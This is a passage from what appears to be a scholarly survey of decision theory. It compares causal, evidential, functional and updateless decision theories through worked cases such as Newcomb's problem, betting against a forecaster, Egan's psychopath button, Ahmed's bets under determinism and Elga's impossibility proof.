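With the reversed forecaster, a bettor who starts out expecting to bet small does bet small. She loses 2 on average and thinks the Big Bet would have lost her 20, although people who take the Big Bet win 20 on average. These patterns do not arise under EDT, because b does not appear in its formula. EDT favours the Small Bet with the original forecaster (+2 against -20) and the Big Bet with the reversed one (+20 against -2).

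Fusco, following Joyce, points out that Newcomb's problem is unusual in that your expectations about your own choice affect how much money you expect to get, but never which act looks better.

### Advice that depends on a prediction

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, regards both patterns as faults in CDT. He thinks an act shouldn't become forbidden, or stop being forbidden, because you are going to do it. But he thinks CDT compares the acts correctly. Suppose a friend can see where Death is waiting. She will think going to the other city would save your life, even if she knows you won't go there.

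The bettor's friend would think something similar. If she knew which opponent the original forecaster had picked, she would advise the Small Bet against the strong one and the Big Bet against the weak one. Since the forecaster is right 75 per cent of the time, the friend's advice would have a 0.75 chance of being the opposite of what the bettor does.

The same instability can also arise when the act influences the result. In another of Gallow's cases, an oracle who sees the future tells you that the coin you are about to toss will land tails. You can toss a white coin with nothing at stake, or a black coin that lands heads two times in three and that wins you $90 on heads and loses you $90 on tails. If you are going to toss the white coin, the oracle was talking about that coin, and tossing the black one would have been worth $30 on average. If you are going to toss the black coin, you will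 lose $90. If your credence that you will toss the black coin is c, its utility is 30(1 - c) - 90c = 30 - 120c. It looks better than the white coin when c is below 0.25 and worse when c is above 0.25.

Some decisions look unstable only because the theorist has used the wrong counterfactuals. Suppose somebody will toss a fair coin once, whether or not you bet. You can bet on heads, to win $100 or lose $50, and the oracle has foretold tails. If the theorist says that a bet you don't take would have had a 50 per cent chance of winning, the bet's utility is 25 - 75c, where c is now your credence that you will bet. CDT would then advise you to bet if you were fairly sure that you wouldn't. Because your bet doesn't affect the toss, Gallow holds the result fixed at tails, so the bet is worth -50 whatever you expect to do.

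This correction does not help the bettor, because her calculation already holds the opponent fixed. Only her opinion about which opponent she faces changes.

### Ratifiable acts

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Richard Jeffrey added to EDT the requirement that an agent should choose only a ratifiable act, meaning one that still looks best once she supposes that she has decided on it.

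This is possible because deciding on an act and performing it are separate events, and something could intervene between them. Suppose Newcomb's predictor responds to people's decisions and is right 95 per cent of the time. If you have decided to take one box, the million is 95 per cent likely to be there whichever act you then perform. Taking one box is then worth $950,000 and taking both is worth $951,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If you have decided to take both, taking both is worth $51,000 and taking one is worth $50,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. An evidentialist who accepts the ratifiability test will therefore agree with CDT.

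The ratifiability test doesn't settle the choice in either betting case. With the original forecaster, it rules out both bets, because whichever bet she has decided on, the other is better by 18. With the reversed forecaster, both bets are ratifiable, so it rules out neither.

An obvious fix is to choose the act with the highest value given that she does it, considering only ratifiable acts if there are any. This gives the Small Bet with the original forecaster, the Big Bet with the reversed one, and two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Many people would accept all three answers, but adding another option can make the rule give a bad one. Suppose the original bettor can also forfeit the match at a cost of 5, and the forecaster sends an unbeatable opponent to anyone he expects to forfeit. If she has decided to forfeit, the Small Bet would lose 10 and the Big Bet would lose 100, so forfeiting is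 ratifiable. The other two acts still are not. Under this rule, she forfeits and loses 5, although people who take the Small Bet win 2 on average.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), models the bettor's changes of mind as a process that may come to rest. At each step she works out the utility of each act, using her current credences about what she will do. She also works out the value of the status quo, which is the average of these utilities weighted by those credences:

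SQ = Σ P(A) × U(A).

She then becomes more confident that she will perform acts that are better than the status quo. In one of the rules that Fusco reproduces, her new credence in an act A is

P′(A) = (k × P(A) + g(A)) / (k + Σ g),

where g(A) is the amount by which U(A) exceeds SQ, or zero if it does not, and Σ g is the total of these amounts over all her acts. A larger k makes her change her mind more slowly.

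If the original forecaster starts with b = 0.2, the Big Bet is worth 12, the Small Bet is worth 1.2 and the status quo is worth 3.36. With k = 100, the first step raises b to about 0.26, and further steps bring it to the equilibrium at 0.5, where both bets are worth nothing and she has no reason to move. With k = 1, she overshoots to 0.92, falls back to 0.06 and keeps jumping from one side of 0.5 to the other. Whether she reaches the equilibrium therefore depends on how cautiously she deliberates.

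One answer to what she should do at the equilibrium is to perform a mixed act, such as tossing a coin to choose the bet, but this requires a coin or something like it. Frank Arntzenius avoids the requirement by holding that decision theory recommends states of belief and not acts, so it has nothing further to recommend once her credence reaches 0.5. For Joyce, the equilibrium matters because she should not act on a utility until she has used all the evidence that her deliberation provides. If the bets are then equally good, she may take either.

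Neither Arntzenius nor Joyce gives her a reason to prefer the Small Bet, and this can be expensive. Somebody who always takes the Small Bet will average +2. If she is equally likely to take either bet, and the forecaster still predicts her as well as before, she will average 0.5 × (-20) + 0.5 × 2 = -9. If he cannot foresee her coin toss, and is equally likely to pick either opponent, she will average 0.

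The causalist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that people who bet small do well because they tend to face weak opponents. But the reply is less convincing here because no single bet is best against both opponents, whereas in Newcomb's problem taking both boxes is better whatever the second box contains.

With the reversed forecaster, the equilibrium depends on her starting credence, b. If b starts at 0.4 and k = 1, it falls to 0.16, then to 0.05, and she ends up taking the Small Bet. If b starts at 0.6, it rises and she ends up taking the Big Bet. Her average winnings differ by 22 depending on this initial hunch about herself, for which she may have had no good reason.

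Fusco objects to this reliance on the starting point. In her example, you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. Years of habit make you 75 per cent confident you will stay. The expected value of staying is $7.50 and that of going is $3.75, so under Skyrms's rules you become surer of staying and collect $10. Fusco would also permit you to take the bus. On the way, you will grow more confident that the money is in Secaucus, and by the time you arrive you will think you chose well.

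She proposes keeping ratifiability but dropping the requirement that each step of deliberation lead towards what currently looks better. That allows the reversed bettor to take the Big Bet from any starting point, but it also allows her to take the Small Bet. It also leaves the original bettor without a ratifiable act unless she can randomise.

### Egan's button

Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) gives cases in which many people think that only one act is reasonable and that CDT recommends the other. In the best known, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure he is not a psychopath, but also fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

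The following numbers are invented. Not pressing is worth 0, pressing is worth +10 if Paul is not a psychopath and -100 if he is. His credence that he is one is 0.9 given that he presses and 0.01 given that he does not. Let p be his credence that he will press. Then

P(psychopath) = 0.01 + 0.89p

U(press) = 10 - 110 × P(psychopath) = 8.9 - 97.9p.

If Paul has hardly considered pressing, p is near 0 and pressing looks better by 8.9. Pressing doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so under CDT he uses the low probability in both rows. Most of Egan's readers think he should not press the button, because pressing would be strong evidence that he is about to die.

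Defenders of deliberation reply that Paul has not finished thinking. As he becomes inclined to press, he gets evidence that he is a psychopath, which makes pressing less attractive. His deliberation settles when p is 1/11, where both acts are worth 0. This avoids the embarrassing advice to press without hesitation. But on Joyce's view Paul may still press, and many who share Egan's intuition think he should not press at all. Requiring ratifiability does not help either, because neither act is ratifiable.

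The original bettor is in much the same position as Paul. Her Big Bet looks good only while she does not expect to take it, and she would lose much more by being wrong about it than by being wrong about the Small Bet. If Paul should not press the button, it is hard to see why she should be free to take the Big Bet. The causalist can reply, using Gallow's informed friend, that a friend who knew Paul was not a psychopath would tell him to press. But Paul has no such friend, and he has to act on the evidence he will have when he acts.

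### A bet on what the past has settled

Arif Ahmed devised a pair of bets in which the dominant bet is certain to lose. *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents them as Billy's offer to Suzie. Suzie is a soft determinist, which means she believes both that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does and that she is free to choose. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now takes Bet 2.

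| | P | not P |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +10 | -1 |
| Bet 2 | +1 | -10 |

If q is her credence in P, then CDT gives

U(Bet 1) = 10q - (1 - q) = 11q - 1

U(Bet 2) = q - 10(1 - q) = 11q - 10.

She cannot affect the state of the world millions of years ago, so q is the same for both acts, and Bet 1 is better by 9 whatever q is. But she knows that P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2. She is therefore certain to lose 1 if she takes Bet 1 and to win 1 if she takes Bet 2, so EDT favours Bet 2.

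Bet 1 could pay 10 only if the past determined that Suzie would take Bet 2 and she took Bet 1 anyway. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, this possibility is relevant to her choice, because if she had chosen differently, the past would have been the same and a small violation of the actual laws, such as one extra neuron firing, would have allowed the other act. *Causal Decision Theory is false* concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting that the laws will fail in the next few minutes, though Suzie is certain they won't.

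A causal decision theorist who uses Lewis's counterfactuals can't delete the cells that pay +10 and -10, even though Suzie knows that neither outcome will occur. Before she decides, she has some credence that P is true, and if P is true, it would still have been true if she had taken Bet 1. Her calculation must therefore give the +10 some weight.

The case resembles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and a committed two-boxer might accept Bet 1 for the same reason they take both boxes. The paper gives two grounds for treating the cases differently. First, everyone who heard about the bets, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2, including the causalists, who denied that their theory favours Bet 1. Second, Suzie only needs to believe in determinism, which many sober people accept, rather than in a fantastic predictor.

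The causalist might respond by denying that anyone whose acts are determined is free to choose. In reply, the paper describes laws that make acts and past states merely probable. Let Q be a proposition about the past that is 20 per cent likely given one act and 80 per cent likely given the other. The first act yields +3 if Q is true and -1 if it is false, and the other yields +1 and -3. CDT favours the first act because it is better by 2 whether or not Q is true, though its expected payoff conditional on doing it is 0.2 × 3 - 0.8 × 1 = -0.2, against +0.2 for the other. This version is less persuasive because the dominant act no longer guarantees a loss, and someone who takes both boxes from a fallible predictor already accepts choosing a dominant act with a lower conditional expected payoff.

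### Elga's proof

Ahmed's argument leaves open whether a better version of CDT could avoid the trouble. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that a very large class of theories cannot. He calls a theory suppositional if it values an act A by taking the agent's credences, transforming them by supposing that she does A, and averaging over the result. EDT and the versions of CDT due to Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce are all suppositional, and differ only in how the supposition works.

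Let D be a deterministic theory of the laws of nature that you think more likely than not. You can raise your hand or keep it down. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that you raise your hand now. Elga describes two situations in which you have the same credences but want different things.

In "Betting on the laws", you affirm D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. You get 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. Since you think D is probably true and you cannot influence it, you should presumably raise your hand.

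In "Newcomb on the past", you get M if H is true, and a further T if you keep your hand down. H is a claim about 1900, so you can't influence it, and you get T more by keeping your hand down whether or not H is true. This is Newcomb's problem with H in place of the full box, so a two-boxer should keep her hand down.

To show that no suppositional theory gives both answers, Elga assigns letters to the probabilities that result from supposing each act.

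| | H and D | H and not D | not H and D | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from the definition of H. If D and H are both true, you raise your hand, and if D is true and H is false, you don't.

In "Betting on the laws", raising your hand is worth the probability of D on that supposition, which is a. Keeping it down is worth the probability that D is false, which is d + f. So the theory must have

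a > d + f.

In "Newcomb on the past", raising your hand is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T. The second must be greater however small T is compared with M, so

a + b ≤ d.

So a is at most d - b and also greater than d + f. Then d + f < d - b, so f + b < 0. But f and b are probabilities, so their sum cannot be negative.

The table also shows how each kind of counterfactual goes wrong. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident of D. If you hold D fixed on both suppositions, a and e are both 0.9. Then H is at least 90 per cent likely if you raise your hand and at most 10 per cent likely if you keep it down, so you will "one-box" when M is large. If you hold H fixed instead, then a + b = d, so a cannot be greater than d + f, and denying the theory you believe will be at least as good as affirming it. Holding both fixed would require a = e and d = a + b. Since d + e + f = 1, it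 would follow that 2a + b + f = 1, so your credence in D could not be above one half.

Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* had identified the underlying difficulty. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together entail what you do, so you cannot hold both fixed and vary the act, even though you control neither.

A causalist could accept that it is sometimes wrong to affirm a theory one believes, take one box in cases like "Newcomb on the past", or give up suppositional theories. Each option rejects an assumption that Elga finds attractive. He wishes he could keep all three and does not choose which to reject.

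### Credences that move with the prizes

Fusco thinks that CDT can give both answers Elga wants, because the agent doesn't have to act on the same credences in both situations. If the prize for affirming D leads you to raise your hand, you become confident that you will raise it, and therefore confident of H. In "Newcomb on the past", the extra T leads you to keep your hand down, and you become confident that H is false. You begin both situations with the same credences but act on different ones, whereas Elga's proof compares acts under a single set of credences.

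Elga could answer by having you face both problems at once. Fusco replies that this is a new problem, in which the payoffs add up and neither act has to dominate. Suppose you can collect $1,000 by keeping your hand down, and someone offers you another $2,000 if you raise it and D is true, or if you keep it down and D is false. You could reasonably raise your hand, since you are nearly sure to get the $2,000. If the new prize were only $100, you should keep your hand down, because the $1,000 would outweigh it whether or not D is true.

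Fusco is right that the prizes can change what you expect to do, but this does not seem to be enough. Suppose you have become certain that you will raise your hand, and you are still 90 per cent confident of D. H is then at least 90 per cent likely. If you hold H fixed and suppose that you keep your hand down, D must be false wherever H is true. Denying D therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being right, and affirming it has only a 90 per cent chance. Kment proves more generally that when the past is held fixed, denying the theory never comes out worse than affirming it, whatever the agent's credences. To get the answer Elga wants, you would have to hold the laws fixed in this case and the past fixed in the other.

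Elga mentions a theory that does this by using different suppositions in different contexts. He thinks it would be hard to say when each supposition applies, especially in decisions that combine the two problems.

### Other counterfactuals

In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara blames the problem on the standard theory of counterfactuals, because in a deterministic world it implies that either the laws of nature or the distant past would have been different if you had chosen differently.

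Some philosophers hold that if Suzie had taken the other bet, the past would have been slightly different, and so would the truth value of P. This gives the right answer in her case, but Kment shows that a small change to the bet brings the problem back. The new proposition is that the laws, whatever they are, combine with yesterday's actual state of the universe to determine that she takes Bet 2. If the laws would have been the same whichever bet she took, so would the truth value of this proposition. Bet 1 again looks better by 9, even though she is again certain to lose if she takes it.

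Other proposals try to keep both the past and the laws. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren suggest adding impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals, so that we can consider what follows from a different act even if no possible world combines it with the actual past and laws. They also suggest redescribing the bets in terms that refer to the same thing in every possible world. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow develops a theory in which it is true both that nothing would have violated the laws if you had chosen differently and that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, calls this an interventionist theory, which treats the act as if something outside the system had set it, and says he is not convinced.

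These proposals fit how people ordinarily think about their choices. Nobody who wonders whether to raise a hand supposes that doing so would break a law of nature or change what happened in 1900. But Elga's argument shows that a theory cannot value acts by a probability function over possible worlds if it keeps both H and D fixed when D is more likely than not. Its defenders must say what replaces that function, and why an agent should be guided by combinations of facts that could not all be true.

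### Holding known facts fixed

Kment thinks you should evaluate an act by holding fixed whatever you know your decision does not affect and asking what outcome those facts allow, not by asking what would have happened if you had done it. Suzie knows that if she takes Bet 1, the past and the laws determine that she does. Her decision does not affect this connection, so she should hold it fixed when she evaluates both bets. Bet 1 then has a value of -1 and Bet 2 a value of +1.

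The same principle supports CDT when the unaffected facts leave the act open. For each way those facts might be, you work out what the act would yield in combination with them, then average the results, weighted by your credences. If the unaffected facts determine the act, only one of your options is compatible with them, and Kment advises evaluating each option on the assumption that it is the compatible one. This amounts to using EDT on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine your act and CDT on the assumption that they don't, then averaging the two, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is.

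This handles Suzie's bets well, but it may preserve little of CDT. Someone certain that her acts are determined must treat Newcomb's problem as an evidentialist does. Even a small credence in determination could favour taking one box. With a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time, EDT favours one box by $899,000 and CDT favours both by $1,000. If both acts received the same weights, and the predictor were equally reliable whether or not her acts were determined, a credence in determination of about 0.0011 would be enough to favour one box. Kment accepts that his account disagrees with CDT about some Newcomb problems, and he rejects the dominance principle that supports two-boxing in all of them.

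### Two boxes without dominance

In *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), Jack Spencer and Ian Wells also reject the principle that it is always irrational to choose a causally dominated act, but they still defend taking both boxes.

In one of their cases, you can take an envelope that contains $40, or box A, or box B. The boxes hold $100 between them, placed there by a reliable predictor called the Frustrater. He put all of it in B if he expected you to take A, all of it in A if he expected you to take B, and $50 in each if he expected you to take the envelope. Whatever you think he predicted, the utilities of A and B add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more, and CDT never permits you to take the envelope. Yet people who take a box nearly always find it empty, while people who take the envelope get $40.

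The conflict with dominance becomes clear if you can also toss a coin to choose between the boxes. However the Frustrater has arranged the money, the toss is worth $50 on average, which is $10 more than the envelope, so dominance favors the toss. But if he can foresee how the coin will land, people who toss it will usually get nothing, and taking the $40 looks sensible.

Spencer and Wells replace dominance with a principle about whether you can be guided by which act is in fact best. In Newcomb's problem, you can know that taking both boxes gets you more than taking one would, and take both for that reason. With the Frustrater, taking the envelope is never the best act, since one of the boxes always contains at least $50. But you cannot use this to find the money, because settling on a box is evidence that the money is in the other one.

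The original bettor is closer to the second situation. Which bet is actually better depends on which opponent she faces, and deciding on either bet gives her reason to think it is the wrong one. A two-boxer who follows Spencer and Wells can therefore take the Small Bet, which averages +2, without giving up the extra $1,000, but she needs another principle to explain why the Small Bet is right.

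## Evaluating policies and decision procedures instead of single acts

The forecaster picked the bettor's opponent last night, before she bet, so he cannot have responded to the bet itself. He responded to something about her that also leads to the bet, such as her habits or the way she reasons. She could therefore compare two ways of deciding, one that ends in the Big Bet and one that ends in the Small Bet, instead of two bets against an opponent already in place. She would then count the forecaster's response among the results of each way of deciding. Decision theories built on this idea favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does, but they differ from EDT in other cases.

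### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare an agent's reasoning to a calculator's computation. Two working calculators that compute 6288 + 1048 will both show 7336, although neither affects the other. In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent likewise treats her own reasoning as a fixed function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. A predictor with an accurate model of her is in effect computing the same function, so when she considers what would happen if the function returned a different act, she supposes that his prediction would have been different too.

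Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Causal dependence is one form of it. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. A coincidental similarity doesn't count. If that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink if someone had bought a green one for Paris.

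Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the three theories so that only one term differs:

EDT: Σ P(s given a) × u(a, s)

CDT: Σ P(s given do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)

FDT: Σ P(s given do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s).

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent has a graph G whose arrows show what influences what. do(X = x) means setting X to x, recalculating everything downstream of X and leaving the rest alone. Under CDT she sets her act, while under FDT she sets the output of her decision function, given her probabilities P and a graph G that includes arrows for logical as well as causal influence. If a Newcomb predictor is right 95 per cent of the time and the box is full with probability p, the theories compare as follows.

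| | What varies with the choice | What stays fixed | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | the act and the payoff | the prediction and the contents | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
| FDT | the function's output, the act, the prediction, the contents | the predictor's method and accuracy | 950,000 | 51,000 |
| EDT | the probability of anything the act is evidence about | only what the act is no evidence about | 950,000 | 51,000 |

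FDT favours taking one box only if the prediction depends on how the agent reasons. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. Under FDT, a blue-eyed agent who knows this should take both, because her eyes would be blue whatever she concluded.

### The bets again

When the opponent sees the stake and tries harder against a large one, both the bet and the function that produced it affect his effort. FDT then gives -20 for the Big Bet and +2 for the Small Bet, as CDT and EDT do.

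When a forecaster has already picked the opponent, FDT's recommendation depends on how he made his forecast. Suppose he models how the bettor decides and is right 75 per cent of the time. FDT then gives the strong opponent the same weights as EDT, 0.75 if she bets big and 0.25 if she bets small. The big bet is again worth -20 and the small bet +2, so she should bet small. The calculation does not use her credence about which bet she will take, so she no longer talks herself out of each bet in turn. If the forecaster instead picks the strong opponent when he predicts a small bet, the values are +20 and -2, and she should bet big whatever she first expected to do.

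But he might instead go by an inherited taste for risk, which affects many people's bets without changing what their reasoning recommends. The opponent then doesn't depend on her function's output. The Big Bet is worth -40 against the strong opponent and +40 against the weak one, and the Small Bet a tenth as much. If q is the probability that she faces the strong one, the Big Bet has an expected value of 40 - 80q and the Small Bet 4 - 8q. The Big Bet is better only if q is below 0.5, so she needs to know whether it is, which leaves her with the same problem she had under CDT.

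*Cheating Death in Damascus* works through a case of this sort that James Joyce discussed in 2012. You can shoot at a tyrant, which is worth +10 if you hit him and -30 if you miss, while not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people bolder and makes them miss. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, compared with one in ten people without it. Two thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about -17. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the lesion can override your reasoning but cannot change the output of your decision function. Whenever your reasoning does control the act, shooting is worth 0.2 × (-30) + 0.8 × 10 = +2, so FDT recommends it. Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, because the cause is outside the theory's control, which is much the same explanation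 that two-boxers give for ending up poor.

### A letter about termites

Levinstein and Soares use a problem called XOR blackmail to separate FDT from EDT. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter. The letter says that either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. He sends it only if this is true. If she receives the letter, should she pay?

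If he is never wrong and she has received the letter, then she has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses. EDT therefore values paying at -1,000 and refusing at -1,000,000, and recommends paying. But paying cannot get rid of termites, so if t is her probability of having them, CDT and FDT both value paying at -1,000,000t - 1,000 and refusing at -1,000,000t. Under FDT, the output of her function affects whether the letter comes, but not whether she has termites.

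This formula includes the $1,000 payment whether or not the letter comes. We can also compare the policies if she pays only when it comes. Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. Someone who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, so she loses 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990 on average. Someone who would refuse gets it only when her house has termites, and she loses $10,000 on average. Among people who get the letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each, but only because refusers with sound houses never get it.

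An evidentialist could avoid the mistake by choosing her policy before any letter arrived, because a policy of paying is not evidence about whether there are termites.

### Choosing before looking

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes this a general rule. The agent does not revise her probabilities when she observes something and then pick the best act. She picks the policy π that looks best from her prior probabilities, and then does whatever it prescribes for what she has observed:

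U(π) = Σ P(w if π) × u(w),

where w ranges over possible worlds and P(w if π) is the prior probability of w on the supposition that she follows π. FDT also avoids conditioning on the observation. It treats the observation as an input, and asks what would follow if the function returned a given act for that input. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they too prefer to evaluate whole policies, though this makes a difference only in some problems with several agents.

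The effect is clearest when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor has put the million in the second box if and only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that both boxes are full. Assume that you will take both if the second is empty, and that she is right 95 per cent of the time. Then

U(leave the $1,000 if both are full) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 950,050

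U(always take both) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000.

The updateless agent leaves the $1,000, even while looking at the million. CDT and EDT both advise taking it.

### Binding oneself in advance

Someone who knew she would face transparent boxes would want to bind herself to leave the $1,000. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, asks whether a theory's bad results still count against it if binding would have prevented them. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued in 2004 that they don't. In their example, Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, ever faster, making infinitely many offers in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Taking any single piece doesn't change whether she takes infinitely many. Both EDT and CDT therefore advise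 her to take each one, and she ends up with 1 - 10 = -9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Meacham points out that excusing theories in this way helps EDT more than CDT. An evidentialist who can bind herself will do so before she sees the transparent boxes, and will probably get the million. A causalist will bind herself only if the prediction hasn't been made yet. If the predictor made it before she was born, she can't influence it, so she won't bind herself and will probably get $1,000.

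Meacham rejects the excuse anyway. If Eve can bind herself, she has more acts to choose from and so faces a different problem. Advice for that problem doesn't help her when she can't bind herself. His alternative, cohesive decision theory, advises people to act as they would have bound themselves to act. Its formula has the same form as the updateless one. The prior is the agent's initial credences, and the policy is a "comprehensive strategy", which assigns an act to every decision problem. He leaves open whether to read "if" causally or evidentially.

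Wolfgang Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), argues that causal decision theorists should take one box even if they haven't bound themselves to do so. An ordinary causal model of a decision includes the act's effects but not its causes. Spohn adds a "reflexive" model, in which the agent's decision situation (her beliefs, desires and intentions) is a cause of her act. In Newcomb's problem the predictor responds to that decision situation, so the decision situation causes both the act and the prediction. An agent who evaluates her decision situation by its effects will include the million among the effects of being set to take one box.

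This argument is less mysterious than FDT because it needs only ordinary causes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* nevertheless calls it a "very non-standard version" of CDT, and a traditional causalist will object that it changes the subject. By the time the agent chooses, the state of mind the predictor examined is in the past. To count that state's effects in favour of taking one box, she has to treat it and her present deliberation as parts of a single cause, which a two-boxer refuses to do.

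### Supposing the impossible

FDT requires an agent to consider what would happen if her decision function returned something other than what it does. But if the function returns "one box" for a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, every conditional with an impossible "if" clause is true, so she cannot use his account to work out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such conditionals FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

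They reply that people often reason this way. Mathematicians work out what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is presumably a contradiction. An agent also needs only a small part of such a theory, enough to say how a prediction would change if her function returned something else. Asking what would happen if she used a different function would not help, because to get the right answer in Newcomb's problem she would still have to suppose that the predictor's model of her changed to match.

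These replies show that people can handle easy cases, but the difficulty arises in ordinary cases too. Pearl's methods can recover a causal graph from observations and experiments, whereas in FDT the theorist has to draw the logical arrows by hand. Levinstein and Soares say that if Death finds you by consulting a reliable appointment book, the book's entry depends on your decision function, even if nobody modelled your mind to write it, but that a prediction from eye colour does not. Both verdicts are plausible, but a bettor whose forecaster compares her with a thousand similar people has no rule for deciding which case hers resembles, and she may need one to choose her bet. Levinstein and Soares concede that FDT still needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough.

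CDT has trouble with counterfactuals too, as Elga's proof showed, but in ordinary cases its followers can test what an act causes by experiment.

### Leaving money in plain sight

The other main objection is that these theories can recommend an act that the agent knows to be worse. An agent who sees that both transparent boxes are full is certain that taking both would get her $1,000 more than taking the one these theories recommend. Schwarz, in a review of FDT, notes that FDT also recommends that a blackmailer's victim reveal his own secret. Blackmailers who foresee this are supposed to leave such people alone, but that doesn't help a victim who has already received a threat.

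Yudkowsky and Soares answer that anyone with advance notice would commit herself to leaving the $1,000, and that if committing to an act is rational, so is behaving as if one had committed to it. They add that an evidentialist would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes, whereas a follower of FDT has no reason to avoid information, because it won't lead her to change her policy. Above all, people who leave the $1,000 tend to get rich. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, someone inclined to take both boxes when she sees that both are full will find the second one empty in 99 cases out of 100.

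It matters to causalists that a commitment made before the prediction helps bring about the million, while leaving the $1,000 afterwards does not. The argument from commitment does not address this difference. Yudkowsky and Soares try to weaken the causalist reaction with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver will rescue you from the desert only if she believes you will pay her $1,000 once you reach the city, and she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once you are in the city, paying gains you nothing, so people who follow CDT or EDT cannot honestly say that they will pay, and they usually die. Many people who would take both transparent boxes think you should pay the driver, although the two problems have the same structure. However, you owe the driver something for saving your life and have no such debt to the predictor, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these moral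 overtones may explain why people judge the two cases differently.

Levinstein and Soares give a case without such overtones. Death has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Mount Olympus, and he is never wrong. In either city, escaping him is worth 1,000 and dying is worth 0. On Olympus, dying is worth 500, because you get to talk to the gods first, and escaping him is worth -1, because of the effort of the climb. Wherever Death is, you would do better in either city than on Olympus. But since he will have predicted your choice, you will get 0 in a city and 500 on the mountain. FDT recommends Olympus, which seems right. This gives less support to leaving the $1,000, though, because here you don't know where Death is and so can't use the fact that some other act would be better.

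### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that its followers get more utility. This is the "why aren't you rich?" argument applied to theories instead of acts. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends it by comparing decision theorists with pharmacologists, who test a drug by varying it and holding other things constant. In Newcomb's problem, if we vary the act and hold fixed whatever it does not cause, including the prediction, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory that people use, the prediction becomes one of the effects, and theories that recommend one box earn far more. On this view, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about what causes what and disagree only about what to vary. In the smoking case, both tests favor smoking, because neither the act nor the theory affects the gene, and refraining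 only loses the pleasure.

Causalists sometimes say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Greene replies that the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, however a person arrives at it. By contrast, if a demon killed everyone who believed in CDT, we would learn nothing about the theory from their deaths, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu drug would not show that the drug is useless.

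Greene tests theories because it would be odd if rationality, like false beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck, could keep a person from getting what she wants. Causalists can accept that it sometimes does. They already grant that becoming a one-boxer before the prediction would be beneficial, and Greene concedes that no puzzle remains for someone who cares only about the effects of acts.

This defence also does not justify all of FDT's recommendations. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, her decision theory cannot have influenced the prediction. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her own rationality. FDT still recommends taking one box in this case, because logical dependence need not run forward in time.

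### Sjölander's structural equations

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. His framework uses structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes and a random term. An agent is one set of values, ε, for all the random terms. Two of the variables are D, the decision theory she follows, and M, her subjective model of the world. He measures the performance of a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility in the population if somebody, such as a legislator or a teacher, set everyone's D to d.

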